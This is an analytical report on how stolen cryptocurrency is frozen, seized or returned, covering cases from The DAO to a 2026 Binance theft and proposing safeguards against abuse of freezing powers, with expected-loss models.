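The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 a thief used a flaw in its code to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million, which was a third of the fund. The fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In that time developers wrote new software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. Most of the network adopted the software in July.

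Some participants rejected the forced transfer and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still had the coins. According to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith, the version with the transfer kept the Ethereum name and most of the supporters.

Ethereum has not repeated the 2016 reversal, which was made while the stolen money stayed in one place. When some people asked for another after the Bybit theft in 2025, Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developers, replied that the thieves could move the ether immediately, so undoing the theft would also have undone many unrelated payments.

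Flow, a smaller blockchain, ran into that problem in December 2025. An attacker created counterfeit tokens and moved about $3.9 million off the network before validators halted it. The Flow Foundation planned to restore the record to a point before the attack, which would have erased several hours of everyone's payments. Operators of bridges, which move tokens between blockchains, objected. Customers who had moved tokens out of Flow during those hours would have had them twice, once on each chain, and those who had moved tokens in would have lost them. The foundation dropped the plan and had the counterfeit tokens destroyed instead.

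### Validators that refuse to process a payment

In October 2022 an attacker forged about 2 million BNB, worth more than $566 million, on BNB Chain, the network associated with the exchange Binance. At Binance's request, the validators suspended the network within hours. Blockworks' *Binance’s Crypto Dips on Heels of Confirmed Exploit on BNB Chain* reports that the attacker had moved about $110 million to other blockchains by then, so roughly 81% of the forged value remained on BNB Chain. The suspension was practical because BNB Chain had only a few dozen validators, but it also stopped every honest user from making transactions.

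In May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, and moved about $60 million of it to Ethereum. Sui's validators then froze about $162 million by ignoring any transaction from the thief's addresses, a narrower response that let other users keep transacting.

On Sui, a transaction needs signatures from validators who hold at least two thirds of the deposits, so validators holding just over a third can freeze an address by refusing to sign. Returning the money takes much wider agreement, because validators have to adopt new software that moves tokens without the thief's signature. A week after the Cetus theft, Sui's validators and depositors voted on doing this, and about 91% approved. Cetus compensated victims for much of the remaining loss from its reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation.

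### How Arbitrum's council moved a thief's ether

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether that customers have locked up to earn rewards. Kelp's bridge released rsETH on one blockchain when it received a message that the backing existed on another, and only one verifier had to approve the message. On 18 April 2026 attackers got that verifier to approve a false message, and the bridge released 116,500 unbacked rsETH, about 18% of the supply, nominally worth $292 million.

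Selling that many would have crashed the price, so the attackers deposited them as collateral with Aave and two smaller lending applications and borrowed about $236 million of genuine ether. They had no reason to repay, so the losses fell on Aave's lenders as well as on holders of rsETH.

The attackers sent 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address on Arbitrum, a layer-2 network on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum receives messages from Ethereum through a contract called the Inbox. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, and any nine can change the network's contracts immediately in an emergency. The council used this power on 20 or 21 April, depending on the time zone.

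Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) explains how the council froze the stolen ether. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that could mark a message as coming from any address. It then sent a message, marked as coming from the thief, that transferred the ether to an address that only a vote of the Arbitrum DAO, the network's token holders, can unlock. Finally, it restored the old Inbox. These steps happened in one Ethereum transaction, so either all of them took effect or none did. Arbitrum kept running throughout.

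The record therefore contains a transfer from the thief's address that the thief never signed, though the council did not alter any earlier entry. A member said the council acted after "countless hours of debates" and with input from law enforcement. The council stopped 24% of the amount taken.

Travers Smith suspects that many Arbitrum users did not know the council could do this. Such power is common among layer-2 networks. L2BEAT, which monitors them, found that 79 of 83 networks give users no time to withdraw before a code change takes effect, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

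### Who gets the Kelp money

Arbitrum's token holders began voting on 30 April on whether to release the ether to Kelp's victims. The next day a New York law firm served a restraining notice that barred the DAO from moving it. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that the firm's clients hold three unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea, worth more than $877 million before interest. The clients include relatives of a man killed by the North Korean government. The relatives won over $300 million in 2015.

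American law lets people with terrorism judgments against certain states collect from those states' property. The claimants argue that if North Korea stole the ether, the ether is North Korean property. LayerZero, whose technology Kelp's bridge used, had attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

Aave LLC, one of the companies behind the lending application, asked the court to lift the notice or make the families post a bond of at least $300 million. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports Aave's arguments that nobody has proved Lazarus committed the theft and that a thief does not own what he steals. The second argument seems stronger because it holds even if Lazarus was responsible.

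The vote passed with 90.96% in favour, and almost everyone else abstained, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). In the latest reported ruling, later that month, Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan allowed the DAO to complete its vote and send the ether to a wallet that Aave LLC controls, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Aave agreed to obey the restraining notice as if the families had served it on Aave directly. The judge did not decide who is entitled to the money or whether the families must post a bond.

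Before the council acted, courts could do little about the ether because the thief held the key. After the council moved it, an American court could bind the people who controlled it, and other creditors came forward to claim it. Anyone who freezes money that investigators attribute to North Korea is likely to face similar claims.

### Relief funds

Aave, Kelp, LayerZero and others also set up a fund for Kelp's victims, called DeFi United. By 4 May it had raised about 137,700 ether, worth nearly $327 million. That is 112% of the amount stolen, so it could easily be mistaken for a full recovery.

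The total apparently includes the 30,766 frozen ether. Without them, the fund had about 106,900 ether, or $254 million, from companies and individuals rather than from the thief. Consensys, a software company, and its founder Joseph Lubin pledged 30,000 ether. Mantle, another network, offered 30,000 as a loan, and Aave's founder gave 5,000 of his own. At most 22% of the fund was recovered ether, and the restraining notice applied to all of it.

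Users of Drift, an exchange robbed that same month, got a weaker promise of repayment. Tether, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDT, committed $127.5 million towards a pool that will fill from Drift's future revenue. Users receive tradable tokens that represent a claim on the pool. Their repayment depends on whether people keep using Drift, which has just lost half its deposits.

A relief fund needs donors with something to protect. Aave's backers had a lending business at risk, but no one has a similar stake in repaying the victims of an abandoned contract.

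### An application that obeyed a court

In February 2022 a thief stole about $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading firm with a stake in Wormhole, replaced the missing ether within a day. The thief later deposited some of the stolen funds in vaults at Oasis, an application run by Oazo Apps, and borrowed against them.

A year after the theft, a Jump affiliate obtained an English High Court order requiring Oazo to use a known weakness in the vault software to take the assets out without the thief's key. The assets were worth about $225 million. Repaying the thief's loan left roughly $140 million, or 44% of the amount stolen. This went to Jump, since Wormhole's users already had their money.

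Oazo had not designed its software to allow this, and an application's operators may not know they have such a power until a judge orders them to use it. Travers Smith concludes that victims should now look at who governs the place where stolen assets are held, because a court may be able to order those people to act.

### Issuers that freeze their own tokens

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole more than $6 billion from Binance in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance puts the loss at $6.34 billion and the analysis company Elliptic at $6.43 billion, because they value the tokens differently. The US government attributes the theft to North Korea, which denies involvement.

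Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens by adding the address that holds them to a blacklist in the token's contract. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives a timeline from the analysis company TRM Labs, in which the theft began at 20:05 UTC and the thieves had taken most of the money within about 20 minutes.

| Who acted | Time after the theft began | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 56 minutes | $971 million of USDT, later about $1.77 billion |
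| Circle | 59 minutes | $823 million of USDC, its dollar stablecoin |
| Ripple | 1 hour 56 minutes | $40.5 million of RLUSD, its dollar stablecoin |
| World Liberty Financial | 2 hours 5 minutes | $27.8 million of USD1, its dollar stablecoin |
| Arbitrum's council | 4 hours 3 minutes | About $30 million of ether and Arbitrum's own token |

These freezes total about $2.7 billion, or 42% of TRM's estimate of the loss, and stablecoin issuers account for about 99% of that amount. Nobody has frozen the 18,270 stolen bitcoin or the ether on Ethereum itself.

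White's early count in *Binance hacked for around as much as $5.5 billion, some frozen* suggests that Circle froze about 97% of the stolen USDC and Tether at least 89% of the USDT. Tether's share was probably lower, since TRM found that the thieves had sold about $325 million of USDT and put another $360 million into lending applications.

Issuers don't always act this quickly. In 2024 the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT accused Circle of taking more than four months longer than rival issuers to blacklist addresses linked to Lazarus.

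Freezing stolen tokens leaves the victim without the money. Tether can destroy blacklisted tokens and issue new ones to the victim, and it has returned about $1.2 billion this way. Circle's contract has no such function.

The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) announced a suit to forfeit $1.1 billion of the stolen assets. It also credits the United States with helping in the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion. That figure, 45% of the loss, does not separate money returned to the victim from money only frozen or seized. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites an independent investigator's estimate that about $32 million, or 0.5%, had come back. But that is the money Arbitrum's council moved, and token holders must still vote before anyone receives it. Binance had replaced all its customers' assets by 13 November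 from its own money and insurance funds, when almost nothing had been recovered. By late November it had still not confirmed the return of any stolen assets.

### What it costs a thief to escape

The thieves knew that issuers could freeze stablecoins, so they sold theirs at a loss. They exchanged the $325 million of USDT for about 122,300 ether, paying roughly $2,650 each when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350, and lost more than a tenth of the value. Bitquery, which analysed the trades, estimates that the thieves lost about $119 million in total to bad prices. Most of that went to traders, automated bots and the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks.

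A freezing power therefore reduces the thief's takings even on tokens that escape it, although the victims don't benefit from that.

The rest of the money has kept moving. By 7 November Elliptic had traced about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Between 17 and 20 November the thieves moved about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, mostly to new addresses in batches of 12,000. They also put bitcoin through coinjoins, which merge many people's payments into one transaction to hide who paid whom. Elliptic counted more than 27,000 wallets, 16 blockchains and 90,000 transactions while tracing the funds.

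Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi on 18 November. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance can serve the order on the blockchain, and that investigators can extend its list of 26,000 addresses. The Bitcoin network will still process payments from listed addresses. The order matters if the coins reach an exchange or another firm that must obey it, and even then someone must recognise them after the coinjoins.

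### Thieves who give the money back

In August 2021 a thief took about $610 million from Poly Network, a bridge between blockchains, and began returning it the next day. Almost all of it was back within two weeks. In March 2023 a thief took about $197 million from Euler, a lending application. Euler offered to let the thief keep a tenth, then offered a $1 million reward for information. The thief returned nearly everything within three weeks of the theft.

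These are the best outcomes on record, but they depended entirely on the thief. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* mentions a theory that the Poly Network thief was hoping for a lighter punishment. That hope might sway someone who could be arrested, but it would do little to sway a North Korean unit that steals on its government's behalf. TRM attributes $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to North Korea.

### Police who find the keys

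Thieves took about 119,750 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016. In February 2022 American investigators seized about 94,640 of them, or 79%, after decrypting a file in the suspect's online storage that listed the private keys. The keys allowed the government to sign transactions transferring the coins, as any owner could.

Waiting helped in this case because the coins rose in value. The stolen coins were worth about $72 million in 2016, and those that investigators seized were worth about $3.6 billion in 2022. Bitfinex had long since repaid customers for their losses in dollars by then, and waiting would not have helped a customer who needed the money in 2016.

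Recovered funds can be stolen again. In 2024 someone took about $20 million of the recovered Bitfinex funds from a US government wallet. The thief returned most of it but kept $345,000, according to Merkle Science.

### Bybit

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion, almost all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. Weeks later, about $43 million, or 3%, had been frozen, and investigators eventually lost track of more than $1 billion. Bybit borrowed and bought ether so that it could keep paying its customers.

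Basis Desk compares this 3% with the 44% that Elliptic reported for Binance and attributes the difference to quick containment. Novaknown gives a better explanation, that Binance held a lot of stablecoins while Bybit held ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it.

### The cases compared

| Theft | Taken | Frozen, seized or given back | Share | Returned to victims | Time to first action | What made it possible |
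|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | $50–60 million | All | 100% | All, on the main chain | 33 days | Code that held the ether for weeks, and a majority of the network |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | $566 million | $456 million | 81% | Doesn't apply, as the coins were forged | Hours | Few validators |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | 73% | $162 million | Hours | Validators ignoring the thief, then a vote |
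| Kelp DAO, 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% | None as of the May ruling | 2 to 3 days | A council with emergency keys |
| Wormhole, 2022 | $320 million | $140 million | 44% | $140 million, to the firm that covered the loss | 1 year | A flaw in the vaults and a court order |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.43 billion | $2.9 billion | 45% | None confirmed | 56 minutes | Issuers' blacklists |
| Poly Network, 2021 | $610 million | Nearly all | About 100% | Nearly all | 1 day | The thief's decision |
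| Euler, 2023 | $197 million | Nearly all | About 100% | Nearly all | 5 days | The thief's decision |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 119,750 bitcoin | 94,640 bitcoin | 79% | Prosecutors backed return to the exchange in 2025 | 5½ years | Private keys in online storage |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | $43 million | 3% | At most $43 million | Days | The few tokens that someone could freeze |

### How much comes back in a normal year

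In the median case in the table, about three quarters of the money was frozen, seized or returned, but the yearly totals look very different.

Chainalysis put thefts in 2025 at about $3.4 billion, and North Korea stole more that year than in any previous year (Fortune, 2025). Freezes after the Bybit and Cetus thefts totaled $205 million. Beosin's figures imply losses of about $1.39 billion in the first half of 2026, and the largest known freeze in that period was Arbitrum's, at $71 million.

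| Period | Stolen | Frozen in the cases above | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.4 billion | $205 million | 6% |
| January to June 2026 | $1.39 billion | $71 million | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | At least $7.8 billion | $3.0 billion | 38% |

The shares are minimums because they leave out all smaller freezes. The last row adds only Binance to the first-half total, so it also omits other thefts since June. The jump from 5% to 38% comes from a single case. No source gives a yearly total for money returned to its owners. In these cases, owners got back about 5% of the 2025 losses, almost all of it from Cetus, and no returns are confirmed for 2026.

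A few thefts account for most of the money stolen. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) found that the Kelp and Drift thefts made up 76% of losses from January to April, and The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) adds that they were 3% of incidents. That implies about 65 other thefts, which totaled roughly $180 million and averaged less than $3 million each.

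Those 65 are the usual case, and hardly anyone writes about how their recoveries went. Reporters cover a freeze or a thief who returns $600 million, but not a $50,000 theft with no recovery, and nine council members won't spend days debating a theft that small. AI also makes thefts of that size cheaper to carry out. A designer who expects many small thefts should start by assuming that 5% or less will be recovered, and treat the 45% at Binance as the result for a very large victim that holds billions in stablecoins.

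### What decides the outcome

The Binance theft comes close to a controlled experiment, because the same thieves faced the same investigators on the same night, and the response was equally urgent for USDC and bitcoin. Circle stopped nearly all of the USDC because it issues the currency and maintains a blacklist, but nobody stopped any of the bitcoin, which has no issuer.

When an issuer can freeze a stolen token, speed matters. Circle acted within an hour. Ripple took almost two hours, and by then the thieves had sold $48 million of RLUSD, so Ripple froze only the remaining $40.5 million, or 46% of the total.

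The people with the power to recover stolen funds must also agree to use it. Flow's foundation planned to do so but abandoned the plan. Arbitrum's council took two to three days to act on Kelp's ether, but only about four hours in October, when it had already fully debated the question and had working code.

A rough formula puts these together. The expected share of the haul that someone freezes is

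share = h × 2^(−t/T) × a

where *h* is the share in assets that somebody can freeze, *t* the time they take to act, *T* the time in which half of what remains escapes, and *a* the chance that they agree. Suppose half the haul is freezable, half of what remains escapes every hour, and the chance of agreement is 90%. Acting after 40 minutes freezes about 28% of the haul. Acting after four hours freezes about 3%.

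Arbitrum's council found 30,766 ether after two days because the thief had not moved it, although by that formula the council should have found none. *T* depends on the thief's habits as much as on the system, and it is the hardest of the four to estimate in advance. The designer can determine *h* by listing each asset the system holds and who, if anyone, can freeze it, and can shorten *t* by making sure those people can be reached at any hour.

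## Protecting the power to freeze and reverse from abuse

People who can freeze stolen money within an hour can freeze legitimate money just as quickly. A thief may deceive or bribe them, a hacker may take over their accounts, or a court may order them to act. The power to undo transfers is therefore another target for attackers, and designers have to protect it as carefully as the money.

### How attackers took control of Drift

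Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A five-person security council held administrative power over it, and any two members could approve a change. The law firm Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) reports that, from autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's staff at industry conferences, joined working sessions, helped fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money.

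The attackers eventually misled two council members into approving transactions in advance without understanding that these would hand over control of the exchange. The approvals didn't expire and no timelock delayed their effect, so the attackers could use them whenever they chose. They did so on 1 April 2026 and took about $285 million in twelve minutes. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026) puts the loss at $295 million and attributes the attack to North Korea, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant.

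Even a response as fast as Tether's after the Binance theft would have come too late to stop the withdrawals from Drift. A month after the Drift theft, about $293 million was in four wallets as ether, which no issuer can freeze. Circle had frozen about $3.4 million of USDC, or 1% of the loss.

The published accounts don't mention AI, and these attackers met their targets in person. But many councils work entirely online, where attackers might need only a fake face and voice. The case matters for recovery because a council that can change a system's code to return stolen money, as Arbitrum's did, can also change it to take money.

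### Forged requests from police and victims

An attacker can also deceive the council's members with a convincing fake document. *False Complaints* (2025), by the cryptocurrency theft investigation company zeroShadow, describes how launderers get frozen money released. After one exchange service stopped a suspicious transaction, it received what looked like a police document recommending that it release the money unless it had concrete evidence. The service checked with people who knew the police agency and learned that the document was fake. In another case, a user sent a receipt and a screen recording to show that frozen ether had come from a different service, but that service had no record of the transfer.

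Criminals could also forge requests to freeze honest accounts or reverse their payments. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that criminals were selling access to hacked police email accounts, and that one seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful emergency request. Those requests were for customer data, not freezes or reversals. Kodex, which screens police requests for technology companies, processed 1,597 emergency requests in a year, and 485 of them, about 30%, failed a second check. Some of these may have been genuine requests with poor paperwork, so 30% isn't a forgery rate.

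Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, said some prospective customers worried about fake orders to freeze or seize funds. He described a hypothetical impostor who builds trust by asking only for a freeze, then asks for the money weeks later. AI makes the paperwork easier to forge, but criminals still have to steal a police email address to make it believable.

Thieves can also complain, as honest customers do, that their funds were frozen unfairly. In an account that the exchange MEXC republished, a man said that a service had "unjustly" frozen his 5.73 bitcoin and claimed to have gone to the police. The investigator ZachXBT traced the coins to thefts from American victims, many of them elderly.

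### Recovery scams

Fraudsters also pose as people who can recover stolen money. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, or about $133,000 per complaint. Those losses may include what the victims lost in the earlier scam, so the recovery scammers probably took much less. People aged 60 or over reported $541 million of the total.

Scammers who falsely claim they can recover lost funds pose as law firms, government officials and even staff of the FBI's complaint centre. According to the FBI's *Increase in Companies Falsely Claiming an Ability to Recover Funds*, they charge a fee in advance, then disappear or produce a poor tracing report and ask for more money. Private companies can't issue seizure orders.

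A system that returns stolen money makes this lie more believable. When victims first report a fraud, the operator should tell them who will contact them and how, and that nobody else can speed up the case.

### Freezing the wrong person

In March 2026 Circle froze the USDC in 16 wallets belonging to unrelated businesses because of a sealed civil case in New York. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* reports that the freeze also affected a blockchain bridge and that nobody received advance notice. ZachXBT said a basic look at the transactions would have shown ordinary business activity. Circle released one wallet after public criticism, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026), and three days later it had released five, according to Basu's *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze* (2026).

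Bad tracing can produce the same result. In *Steinhardt v. albertAI.click*, a fraud victim obtained a court order to freeze a list of wallets that included the victim's own. In *Cohn v. Popescu*, an alleged victim froze accounts without evidence tying their owners to the scam. The law firm Cooley's *To Address Crypto Fraud Effectively, Learn How Blockchain Works* (2026) points out that the innocent owners then had to prove their innocence to get their money back.

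A freeze can be badly handled and still catch the proceeds of fraud. In 2025 Tether froze $44.7 million of USDT at the request of a local Bulgarian police department. The Texas company that controlled the wallets sued, alleging that the police had bypassed the proper procedure and ignored its inquiries. But DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police* also reports ZachXBT's finding that the money came from investment scams. A designer should record procedural failures and wrong results separately.

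### Recipients who acted in good faith

If an honest shop accepts stolen stablecoins for the £400 bicycle and the issuer later freezes the tokens, the shop loses both the tokens and the bicycle. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* warns that an issuer can freeze the tokens of an exchange, a fund or a company treasury because a previous holder's money was tainted.

Returning the tokens to the victim could take property from its legal owner, because in American states that have adopted Article 12, the shop may own them free of the victim's claim. Travers Smith adds that an innocent person who loses assets this way could have a claim against the recipient, who may be the original victim, and perhaps against the council that moved them. Anyone who returns stolen tokens should therefore exclude those that someone bought honestly, unless a court decides otherwise, although thieves will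 exploit that exemption, as they can with Pix.

### Political and commercial pressure

Governments can direct freezes at people they want to punish. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle froze more than 75,000 USDC held by people linked to it, according to *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a page on a Florida defence lawyer's site. Circle says it freezes tokens only under a lawful process, to protect users from "arbitrary or politically motivated interference". That policy doesn't prevent mistakes, since the 16 business wallets were frozen in connection with a court case. Tether grants some police requests without a court order, which is faster but relies more on Tether's judgement.

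Issuers also have a financial interest in keeping tokens frozen, because they invest the dollars behind each token and keep the interest, and a frozen token can't be redeemed. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say* reports that New York prosecutors accused Circle of preferring, for this reason, to freeze stolen tokens without returning the money. Circle had at least 119 million USDC frozen at the time. At an assumed 4% interest rate, the reserves behind those tokens would earn about $4.8 million a year. This incentive doesn't prove that Circle acted on it, and Circle has since reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on a way to compensate victims.

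Public pressure, by contrast, discourages firms from freezing accounts. Launderers complain to exchanges' chief executives on social media, and zeroShadow notes that firms often can't defend themselves because the law forbids them to tell suspects why they froze an account. Circle probably corrected a mistake when it partly reversed its freeze of the 16 wallets, but launderers will also have noticed that complaints can work.

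### Why a power to intervene attracts lawsuits

Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said hackers had taken the keys to its bitcoin, worth about $4 billion in 2021. It sued the developers who maintained the software of four Bitcoin networks to make them write code that would restore its control. A High Court judge rejected the claim in 2022 because the developers had no duty to write that code.

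In the Court of Appeal's *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023), three judges disagreed that the case was hopeless. Their reasoning runs in steps:

- Only the developers hold the passwords needed to change the official software, so bitcoin owners arguably entrust their property to them.
- The developers make discretionary decisions on the owners' behalf, which is typical of a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another's interests first.
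- They therefore arguably must not change the code for their own benefit at the owners' expense, and may also have to fix faults that people report.
- If a court decided who owned stolen bitcoin, the duty might extend to writing code that moves it to safety.

The developers replied that they had no such control, because the people running the network could refuse the new code. They also said a rival claimant might get the opposite order from a foreign court. The judges accepted that this risk might be real but didn't think it should end the case. They held only that there was a serious issue to be tried.

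In March 2024 the High Court found that Wright was not Satoshi Nakamoto, contrary to his claim. *COPA v Wright* (2024) records that Tulip dropped its case a month later, before it reached trial. English courts have still not decided whether the duty exists. Travers Smith, which acted in the case, thinks such claims depend mainly on how much control the defendant has. On that test, Bitcoin's developers have a much better defence than a council that has already moved a thief's tokens, as Arbitrum's has, because claimants can point to the move as proof that the council has the power.

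Lacking the function may not be a complete defence either. A Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze 381,000 stolen USDC, which it did immediately. Months later, a judge ordered it to cancel the tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it could not do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour. A tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code, which is close to Tulip's argument against the developers.

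Issuers can be sued for freezing funds and for failing to freeze them. Two Thai businessmen are suing Tether over $42.4 million that it froze on 30 October 2025, 112 days before the date of the seizure warrant, according to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*. Circle faces a class action for failing to freeze the Drift money. Exponential's *The Six-Month Con* reports that critics said Circle had six hours to act, and that Circle replied that it freezes assets when the law requires it. An operator should therefore publish in advance when it will freeze and when it will refuse. This won't stop lawsuits, but it lets a court compare the decision with a rule that customers accepted.

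### Letting few people freeze and many people move money

Freezing and moving money should be separate powers, because a wrongful freeze is much easier to undo than a wrongful transfer. *Volusia County Seizing Cryptocurrency for Forfeiture*, a defence lawyer's account, describes a sealed warrant that ordered an exchange to send a business owner's bitcoin to the police, who were to sell it and pay the alleged victim. If the claim against the owner was wrong, the owner would have to recover money that someone else might already have spent. Separating the powers makes victims wait for a second decision. Arbitrum's council accepted that delay when it left the release of Kelp's ether to a vote.

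The two powers need different numbers of people. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving or bribing each member of a council, and each member has a 70% chance of answering an urgent call within the hour. If the members' chances are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that enough members answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.8% |
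| 2 of 5 (Drift) | 8% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 9 of 12 (Arbitrum) | About 1 in 6 million | 49% |

One or two people should be able to freeze money, because speed matters and a mistaken freeze does limited damage. Moving the money should take about nine of twelve council members, since frozen money can wait until they answer. Crowell recommends at least a majority. However, the table makes large councils look safer than they are, because the same lie may deceive every member. The fake trading firm, for example, befriended Drift's team as a group.

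### Delaying transfers and ending freezes

Freezes should take effect immediately, but administrative changes and transfers should wait. Crowell suggests 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution, which gives council members time to discover that they approved something they didn't understand. The wait also delays urgent repairs, so operators need a power that lets them pause the system but not move anything.

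Freezes can't wait in the same way. *Court filings, blockchain data tie nested exchange to crypto scams* reports that an exchange typically froze suspects' wallets four to five working days after receiving the transaction details, by which time the money was gone.

A freeze should expire after perhaps three days unless a larger group renews it, and after perhaps 30 days unless a court does. Whoever wants a renewal should have to produce new evidence, so that the account holder doesn't have to prove their innocence, as in *Cohn v. Popescu*. But if the court is slow, the freeze may expire and release a thief's money. Drift was still waiting for a warrant a month after the theft, so a court should be able to grant a short extension before it decides the case.

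### Checking claims and charging for false ones

Staff should verify every request through a channel that the claimant didn't choose. If an email claims to come from the police, staff should call a number from a public directory, because a reply to a hacked account would reach the hacker. Some small or foreign police forces will take days to answer, so the operator can freeze the payment on a plausible request and let the freeze expire if nobody confirms it.

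Council members need the same protection before they sign. Drift says its members will use dedicated devices and check the content of each transaction outside the program they sign with. These steps slow every approval, including the routine ones that people are most tempted to sign without checking.

Claimants should also pay a deposit, which they lose if the claim proves false. A false claim pays when

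s × V > (1 − s) × D + c

where *s* is its chance of success, *V* the amount claimed, *D* the deposit and *c* the cost of making the claim. If AI reduces *c* to almost nothing and 2% of false claims for £10,000 succeed, a deposit of about £204 makes them unprofitable. ERC-20R already requires a deposit, but victims who have just lost their savings may be unable to pay one. It also looks exactly like a recovery scammer's fee. The operator should collect it only inside its own app, and waive it for people who can't afford it if their bank or the police support the claim.

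### Publishing decisions and hearing appeals

Circle's mistake with the 16 wallets came to light quickly because its freezes are visible on the blockchain, although the reasons stayed under seal. An operator should publish each freeze when it happens, along with the type of authority behind it. It should publish the full reasons once the case ends, since doing so earlier could warn a suspect or break the law. The operator should also keep private the names of the people who make these decisions, as Drift plans to do, because attackers could use a public list to choose whom to befriend.

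People who had no part in the original decision should decide appeals within a fixed time, and operators should pay compensation for careless mistakes. Thieves will appeal too, with fabricated evidence, so reviewers need time and money to check it. A published route for appeals also gives staff a reason to ignore complaints on social media.

### Testing the rules on Drift and on a forged claim

| Rule | Effect on the Drift attack | Effect on a forged claim |
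|---|---|---|
| Separate freezing from moving | Two misled members could have frozen money but not taken it | The forger gets a freeze, but no money |
| Let few freeze and require many to move | The attackers would have needed more approvals, and might have won them | One deceived employee can still cause a short freeze |
| Delay moving, but not freezing | The best defence, if someone watched the queue and could cancel | The owner has time to object |
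| Make freezes expire | None on the theft, but it could have released stolen money too soon | The harm ends even if the owner does nothing |
| Verify independently | Members might have seen what they were signing, but the firm would still have looked real | The best defence |
| Require a deposit | None, as the attackers willingly put in over $1 million | Discourages mass claims, but not fake police orders |
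| Publish decisions | Useful only if outsiders saw the change before it took effect | The owner or an investigator can spot the mistake |
| Allow appeal | Too late | The owner can recover, but the forger can appeal as well |

Watching the queue is hard because people who have seen hundreds of routine changes stop looking closely. An operator can test whether people are paying attention by adding a harmless, unexplained change and timing how long someone takes to ask about it. If nobody asks before the delay ends, an attacker's change would have gone through too.

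## Comparing the designs by expected loss

Immediate finality costs honest customers nothing and lets thieves keep almost everything. Chargebacks get most of the money back but also pay out on false claims. A designer can compare such different designs by estimating what each would cost in a month:

C = A·p·v·(1−r) + M·f·w + M·d

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attacks in the month | 10,000 |
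| p | Share of attacks that produce a payment to the thief | 2% |
| v | Average theft | £2,000 |
| r | Share of that money kept from the thief | Depends on the design |
| M | Honest payments in the month | 1,000,000 |
| f | Share of honest payments that false claims reverse | Depends on the design |
| w | Average value of those payments | £200 |
| d | Cost of delay and disputes per honest payment | Depends on the design |

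Thieves keep A·p·v·(1−r), and dishonest customers take back M·f·w. Waiting, checks and disputes cost everyone else M·d. *r* includes both money the system stops before the payment settles and money it recovers afterwards. The values in the table and for each design below are invented to show the method, so a designer should replace them with the system's own.

### An example with invented figures

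With these values, fraudsters persuade or trick their way into £400,000 of payments a month. The designs then compare as follows.

| Design | r | f | d | Thieves keep | False claims | Delay and disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate finality | 5% | 0 | 0 | £380,000 | 0 | 0 | £380,000 |
| Recall | 30% | 0 | £0.02 | £280,000 | 0 | £20,000 | £300,000 |
| Holds on payments to new payees | 60% | 0 | £0.05 | £160,000 | 0 | £50,000 | £210,000 |
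| Payer reversal, with sellers' takings held back | 90% | 0.1% | £0.10 | £40,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £340,000 |

Payer reversal loses the least money to thieves but still costs more than holds or recalls, because lying customers take five times as much as thieves do. It would cost less than holds here only if false claims reversed fewer than 350 payments in a million, instead of 1,000.

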